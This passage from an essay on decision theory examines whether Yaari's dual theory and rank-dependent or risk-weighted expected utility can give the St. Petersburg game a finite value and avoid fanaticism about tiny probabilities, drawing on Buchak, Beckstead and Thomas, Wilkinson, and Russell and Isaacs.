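The problem arises because the dual theory leaves money untransformed. With square-root utility, 40 euros is worth only twice as much as 10. The factor of 3 then becomes 1, and the choices imply only that g is convex. But curving the utility function exposes the theory to Rabin's argument again. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues show that rank-dependent utility, which transforms both money and probabilities, is vulnerable to calibration arguments against either transformation.

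### Comparisons with other theories

Two large comparisons of theories appeared in 1994, one by Harless and Camerer and the other by Hey and Orme. According to Guriev, the dual theory did badly in both, worse than expected utility theory and other theories designed to replace it.

Guriev replies that these experiments tested individuals, while the theory suits firms and banks. That may be right, but the paradox was always about what individuals would pay, and the theory doesn't resolve it even for firms, where the case for the theory is strongest. The firm in Guriev's model gives a dollar in the better half of cases a weight of about 0.96, so its weighting function has a slope of about 0.96 at zero, and each layer of the game adds about 96 cents. The firm would pay about 39.50 dollars for the forty-toss game, which has an expected payoff of 41 dollars, and the formula gives the full game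 an infinite value.

### Lottery tickets

A convex g(p) never exceeds p, so a risk-averse agent in the dual theory never pays more than the expected payoff for a lottery ticket. Suppose a 1 dollar ticket offers a one-in-a-million chance of winning 500,000 dollars. It is worth about 13 cents to someone with g(p) = p^1.1, and 0.00005 cents to someone with g(p) = p^2. Yet people buy such tickets. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, summarizes the estimates of g as lying above p for small probabilities and crossing it at about one third.

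Someone can buy the ticket and still put a finite value on the game. Their weighting function can exceed p at one in a million and flatten to zero slope at far smaller probabilities, but then it isn't convex.

Pfiffelmann (2007), in *How to solve the St Petersburg Paradox in Rank-Dependent Models?*, raises the related objection that cumulative prospect theory, as repaired by Blavatskyy and by Rieger and Wang, no longer accounts for people who both gamble and insure. Pfiffelmann proposes a weighting function with a finite slope at zero that still exaggerates small chances enough to explain both habits. Such a function could work when utility is curved, but in Yaari's theory its positive slope at zero would give the game infinite value.

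### The common-ratio effect

The common-ratio effect is the pattern of preferring a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The first preference requires g(0.8) to be below 0.75, and the second requires g(0.2)/g(0.25) to be above 0.75. These two quantities are equal for any power function, so the effect rules out the whole family that gives the game its simplest finite values.

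Some convex weighting functions g give the game a finite value and also fit two common choices: 3,000 dollars for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000, and a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The first choice requires g(0.8) to be below 0.75, and the second requires g(0.2)/g(0.25) to be above 0.75. With g(p) = p^1.1/(2 − p), these quantities are about 0.652 and 0.761, and the game is worth about 9.23 dollars.

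This is consistent with the theorem of Sejdiu and Dierkes that continuous cumulative prospect theory cannot explain both the game and the common-ratio effect. Their theorem concerns gambles with equal expected payoffs, such as a chance p of 3,000 dollars and a chance p/2 of 6,000. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people take the 3,000 when p is 0.9 and the 6,000 when p is 0.002. No convex g allows the second choice, because convexity makes g(p/2) at most half of g(p).

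The theorem assumes that all payoffs are gains, that the utility and weighting functions are continuous and strictly increasing, and that certain ratios have limits. It also assumes that people switch between the gambles at a single probability and take the riskier one at every smaller probability, and that this pattern holds however large the payoffs become. The last condition is unnecessary if utility is a power function, because the pattern then doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs. The linear utility in Yaari's theory is a power function, so the theorem covers his theory.

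One step in the proof is wrong as stated, because the game need not have infinite value when halving a small probability and halving a large payoff have the same proportional effect in the limit. For example, with linear utility, the weighting function g(p) = p/(1 − ln p)^2 gives the game a value of about 3.05 dollars. For linear utility, however, a shorter argument proves the proof's conclusion. If someone takes the riskier gamble at every small p, then g(p/2) is more than half of g(p) for every small p. Beyond some point, each layer of the game is therefore worth more than the one below it, so the layers add up to an infinite value.

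Experiments have found the riskier choice at probabilities like 0.002, but nobody can test it at one in a trillion, so the words "every small p" go beyond the evidence. A non-convex g could fit all the observed choices and still flatten out at probabilities below those tested. Probability weighting may also not fully explain these choices. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave people choices of this kind while varying how the payoffs of the two gambles coincided, and classified only 38 per cent as choosing mainly on the basis of probability weighting.

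Sejdiu and Dierkes recommend discontinuous weighting functions instead. In their example, g jumps from 0 to 0.1 at any positive probability, rises in a straight line to 0.9, and jumps to 1 at certainty. Together with a power utility function of exponent 0.7, it produces the common-ratio effect, and they calculate a price of 5.89 dollars for the game. But the first jump gives the best prize an extra weight of 0.1, and their calculation leaves this out because the full game has no best prize. The forty-toss game has a best prize of about 1.1 trillion dollars, and with these functions the game would be worth about 41 billion dollars. By monotonicity, the full game cannot be worth less than that.

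## Do rank-dependent and risk-weighted theories escape fanaticism?

### Buchak's theory

Few people seem to weight probabilities the way a finite price for the St. Petersburg game requires, but doing so could still be rational. Lara Buchak defends her risk-weighted expected utility theory as an account of rational choice in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The theory's formula reduces to Yaari's when utility is linear in the good at stake, whether that is money, years of life or lives saved.

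According to Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), Buchak reasons that people choose gambles as means to their ends. Improving any possible outcome should then make a gamble better, but the improvement need not count in proportion to its probability. A rational person can therefore give extra weight to the worst cases. Buchak requires g to be strictly increasing because, if it were flat over some range of probabilities, improving the outcomes in that range would add nothing to the gamble's value.

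The game's infinite expected payoff comes from tiny chances of enormous prizes. One might hope that a weighting function giving the game a finite value would also stop such chances from deciding other choices. Otherwise the theory is fanatical, meaning that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure good.

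### Why a finite price is not enough

With linear utility, a chance p of winning N dollars, and otherwise nothing, is worth g(p) × N dollars. If g(p) is above zero, a large enough prize makes this gamble better than any sure x dollars, because N only has to exceed x/g(p). When p is one in a million, someone who goes by expected payoff needs N to be more than a million times x, while someone with g(p) = p^2 needs it to be more than a trillion times x. The second person would pay at most 3 dollars for the St. Petersburg game, but would give up a sure million dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of anything over 10^18 dollars.

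Curved utility changes the size of the prize but not the conclusion, unless utility has an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) make this point about Buchak's theory in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, where they find the theory no better than expected utility theory in this respect.

The standard game has a finite value under p^2 only because its prizes grow slowly enough. Cox and Sadiraj prove that if utility is unbounded and every outcome gets a positive weight, some game of this kind is better than any sure amount. Such a game only needs a payoff on each toss large enough to add at least one unit of value. Under p^2, one example pays 4^n dollars if the game ends on toss n. That payoff gets a weight of 3/4^n, so every toss adds 3 dollars.

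The weighting still greatly changes the value of games with a maximum number of tosses. If this game ends after forty tosses, and pays 4^40 dollars to anyone who reaches the last one, its expected payoff is about 3.3 trillion dollars. Someone with g(p) = p^2 would pay up to 121 dollars for it.

### The same game with losses

Suppose the player must pay 2^n dollars if the first head comes on toss n. The expected payoff is already minus infinity, and a convex g makes the game look even worse. With g(p) = p^2, the loss on toss n gets a weight of 2/2^n − 3/4^n, which is nearly twice its probability when n is large. If the game stops after forty tosses, and a player who reaches the fortieth toss loses 2^40 dollars either way, the expected payoff is −41 dollars and the dual value is about −79 dollars.

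No convex g gives the full losing game a finite value. A chance q of the worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − g(1 − q), which is at least q because g(p) never exceeds p. Risk aversion therefore makes fanaticism about losses worse. Someone with g(p) = p^2 would accept a sure loss of x dollars to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing N dollars once N exceeded about 500,000 times x. Someone who maximized expected payoff would accept it only once N exceeded a million times x.

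Some people may welcome this result. Beckstead and Thomas think the opposite attitude, taking extreme risks with very bad outcomes, would be even harder to defend. But the result means that probability weighting stops remote possibilities from dominating people's choices only when those possibilities involve gains.

### Putting a limit on utility

An upper limit on utility avoids fanaticism, because a small enough chance of even the best prize is then worth less than a modest sure good. Yaari's theory cannot use this solution, because its utility is linear. Buchak's theory can, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that it removes a natural justification for the limit. In her theory, the weighting function represents attitudes to risk, so a limit on utility has to mean that the outcomes themselves stop getting much better.

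The limit also causes trouble at ordinary probabilities. Cox and Sadiraj prove that for any amount x, there is some finite sum L such that the person prefers x + L for sure to an even chance of x or any prize, however large. In one of their examples, an expected-utility maximizer with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.29x), where x is in dollars, prefers a sure 25 dollars to an even chance of 22 dollars or a prize of any size. If this person also weights probabilities by p^2, a sure 23 dollars is enough.

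### Ignoring small chances

The other solution is to let g be zero up to some threshold e. Yaari's axioms permit this, since they require only that g never decrease, but Buchak's strict monotonicity rules it out. Take

g(p) = max(0, (p − e)/(1 − e)), with e = 0.001.

The St. Petersburg game is then worth about 9.99 dollars. Faster-growing prizes cannot make its value infinite, because every prize beyond the tenth counts only as much as the tenth.

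But this person would rather have a 0.0011 chance of a single dollar than a 0.001 chance of any prize at all, because they value the first at about a hundredth of a cent and the second at nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity. They add that long shots just above the threshold can still be preferred to sure prizes. Here, a 0.0011 chance of 10 billion dollars beats a sure million. It is hard to see why that is reasonable if a 0.001 chance of 10 billion is worthless.

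The threshold doesn't remove the weight on unlikely losses either. With this g, a small chance q of the worst outcome gets a weight of q/0.999, so the losing game is still worth minus infinity. To give unlikely losses zero weight, g would have to reach 1 at some p below 1, which no convex g can do.

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) examines a view of this two-sided kind, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting. An outcome counts only if the chance of doing at least as well and the chance of doing no better are both above the threshold. One takes the expected utility of the remaining outcomes and breaks ties by full expected utility, so improving a very unlikely outcome still counts for something. In the notation used here, g is zero up to e, rises linearly to 1 at 1 − e, and stays there.

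Kosonen shows that this view can lead people to pay to remove an option they could ignore for free. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and someone holds a gamble with two stages. With probability 0.98 they win a dollar. Otherwise they face an even chance of winning a dollar or losing a million, but at that point they may walk away with nothing, and they would. Beforehand, however, they disregard the overall 1 per cent chance of losing a million, so they value the gamble without the exit at a full dollar. With the exit, they have a 0.98 chance of a dollar and otherwise get nothing, which they value at about 99 cents. They would therefore pay a small fee to have the exit removed.

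They could avoid the fee by resolving in advance not to use the exit, but they might then have to accept an even chance of losing a million for the sake of a dollar. Anyone with a curved g violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and so faces a similar trap. Under tail discounting, though, the preference for removing the exit doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

Easwaran keeps the weighting function strictly increasing and instead lets it rise without limit. Replacing g(p) with −log(1 − p), for example, gives the worst outcome infinite weight. No prize can then compensate for a lower worst outcome, so a small chance of a huge prize never beats a sure good. But an agent with this weighting function also prefers a sure dollar to a 99.9999 per cent chance of a million.

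### Reckless, timid or intransitive

These solutions all have odd consequences, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that some oddity is unavoidable. They imagine someone with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is below one in 10^21.

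If years of life have linear utility, someone with g(p) = p^2 accepts every swap. Someone with the threshold at 0.001 accepts the first 6,904 swaps, which reduce their chance of living to about one in a thousand, and refuses the next, however many years it offers.

A general argument shows, without any formula, that a theory must be timid, fanatical or intransitive. A theory is timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, if there is some slight drop in probability that no increase in the payoff can make up for. If a theory is not timid, a chain of improvements leads from any sure good to an arbitrarily small chance of some vast prize. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks that gamble above the sure good, which is fanaticism, or what they call recklessness. Rank-dependent theories give each gamble a number, so they cannot be intransitive, and their defenders must choose between timidity and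 fanaticism.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*) recommends fanaticism, at least when moral value, such as lives saved, is at stake. Most people find that absurd, but their intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as willing to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as when the rate was one in a million.

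One of Wilkinson's arguments relies on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number never changes which gamble is better. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either violate this principle or treat two almost identical probabilities as vastly different. Bounded utility violates it. Yaari's theory satisfies it, because doubling all the payoffs doubles a gamble's value, so a Yaari agent with a threshold must accept extreme sensitivity to tiny differences in probability.

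The principle is more convincing for lives than for money. Wilkinson grants that it can be rational to care less about the hundredth dollar than the first, but thinks an additional life is always worth the same. For someone choosing among money gambles, bounded utility may therefore be the less objectionable way to avoid fanaticism, though it means giving up the dual theory.

Wilkinson's other main argument is about events that a choice cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. If the total value of the world has bounded utility, then whether to take a risk today can depend on what happened there. Yaari's theory avoids this when the past is known, since adding the same sure amount to two gambles doesn't change their ranking, but uncertainty about the past is harder to handle. Wilkinson proves that people who reject fanaticism but respect stochastic dominance must sometimes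 prefer a long shot to a sure good only because they are unsure about unrelated events. If known background amounts never affect their rankings, they would choose the sure good whatever they learned about those events.

This seems a serious objection, but rank-dependent theorists cannot avoid it by accepting fanaticism. Under p^2, which is already fanatical, a 0.0005 chance of a million dollars is worth 25 cents, so a sure dollar is better. But if someone already holds a separate ticket with an even chance of a million, adding the long shot raises the total value by about 250 dollars, while adding the sure dollar raises it by only 1. They now prefer the long shot, although they would switch back on learning the ticket's result, whether or not it had won. People with a curved g can face this problem whether or not they are fanatics, so it gives them little reason to become fanatics.

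### Gambles better than all their prizes

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue against preferences that generate the St. Petersburg paradox. Their character Lin maximizes expected payoff and has a ticket for the game. Someone across town offers her a ticket for a separate play of the game, plus 100 dollars, in exchange for hers. The trip costs only 50 dollars, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won 16 dollars. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket won, so the trip was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home.

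Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any finite or countably infinite list of possibilities that covers every case. If one option is at least as good as another given each possibility on the list, and better given some, it should be better overall. A person with g(p) = p^2 would avoid Lin's problem with the tickets, because they value a play of the standard game at 3 dollars and would gladly take the 116 dollars. But if the tickets were for the game that pays 4^n dollars, they would make the same useless trip as Lin.

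Buchak rejects the ordinary version of this principle, which covers finite lists, and Russell and Isaacs say that they are not arguing against theorists who do so. Buchak concedes that when the principle is rejected, more information can make a person's decisions worse by their own standards.

However, fanaticism also conflicts with a principle that rank-dependent theorists otherwise keep. If one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it should be better than the other gamble. Rank-dependent theories satisfy this principle for gambles with finitely many outcomes, because such a gamble's value never exceeds that of its best outcome. Under the weighting function p^2, the 4^n game is better than every prize it can pay, so the principle would require it to be better than itself.

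Beckstead and Thomas show that the conflict doesn't depend on any particular formula. A fanatic can find prizes x_1, x_2, ... such that a 1/2^n chance of x_n is better than getting the previous prize for certain. A game that pays x_n with probability 1/2^n is then better than each of its prizes. The argument otherwise assumes only transitivity and that a gamble is at least as good as another if its outcome is never worse. A threshold or a limit on utility prevents this result, which is an advantage over p^2.

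Russell and Isaacs are unsure whether their own principle is right. They discuss a Methuselah who would prefer any chance above zero of living longer to a sure dollar, provided the chance was of enough extra years. His preferences seem perfectly sensible, but they lead to the same problem as Lin's.

### Infinite and undefined values

Fanatics who weight probabilities still need a way to rank gambles of infinite value. Easwaran develops a proposal by Mark Colyvan to compare gambles in pairs instead of assigning a number to each. For the dual theory, one could line up the payoffs of two gambles from worst to best and add up the weighted differences. Under p^2, the 4^n game and a version that pays one dollar more for every outcome both have infinite value. The second game is better by exactly one dollar, because the difference is a dollar at every position and the weights add up to 1. This ranking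 is sensible, but Lin would still lose her 50 dollars. The two tickets rank equally before the trip, and once she knows what the other ticket has won, her own still ranks above that prize, whatever it is.

Other gambles have no expected payoff, not even an infinite one. In the Pasadena game, the player wins 2^n/n dollars if the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss n, and loses that amount if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, whose sum depends on the order in which the terms are added. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the total moral value of the future may likewise have no expected value. If there is any chance above zero that someone will one day play such a game for moral stakes, the expected value of every present option is undefined, and expected value theory cannot rank any of them.

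Wilkinson discusses sensitivity to risk as a way to avoid fanaticism, without endorsing it, and says that this would require the right combination of risk aversion and risk seeking. Under the dual theory, risk aversion alone is not enough. With the risk-averse weighting function g(p) = p^2, the gains in the Pasadena game add up to a finite amount but the losses do not, so the game is worth minus infinity. The function g(p) = 3p^2 − 2p^3 has zero slope at both ends, which makes both sums finite. It values the St. Petersburg game at about 4.33 dollars and the version with losses in place of gains at about −4.33 dollars.

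This function is not convex, and it gives a small chance q of the worst outcome a weight of only about 3q^2. It also fails when the gains and losses alternate as in the Pasadena game but grow like 4^n, because the value is again undefined. To rule out all such games, either utility must be bounded in both directions or g must be flat near both 0 and 1.
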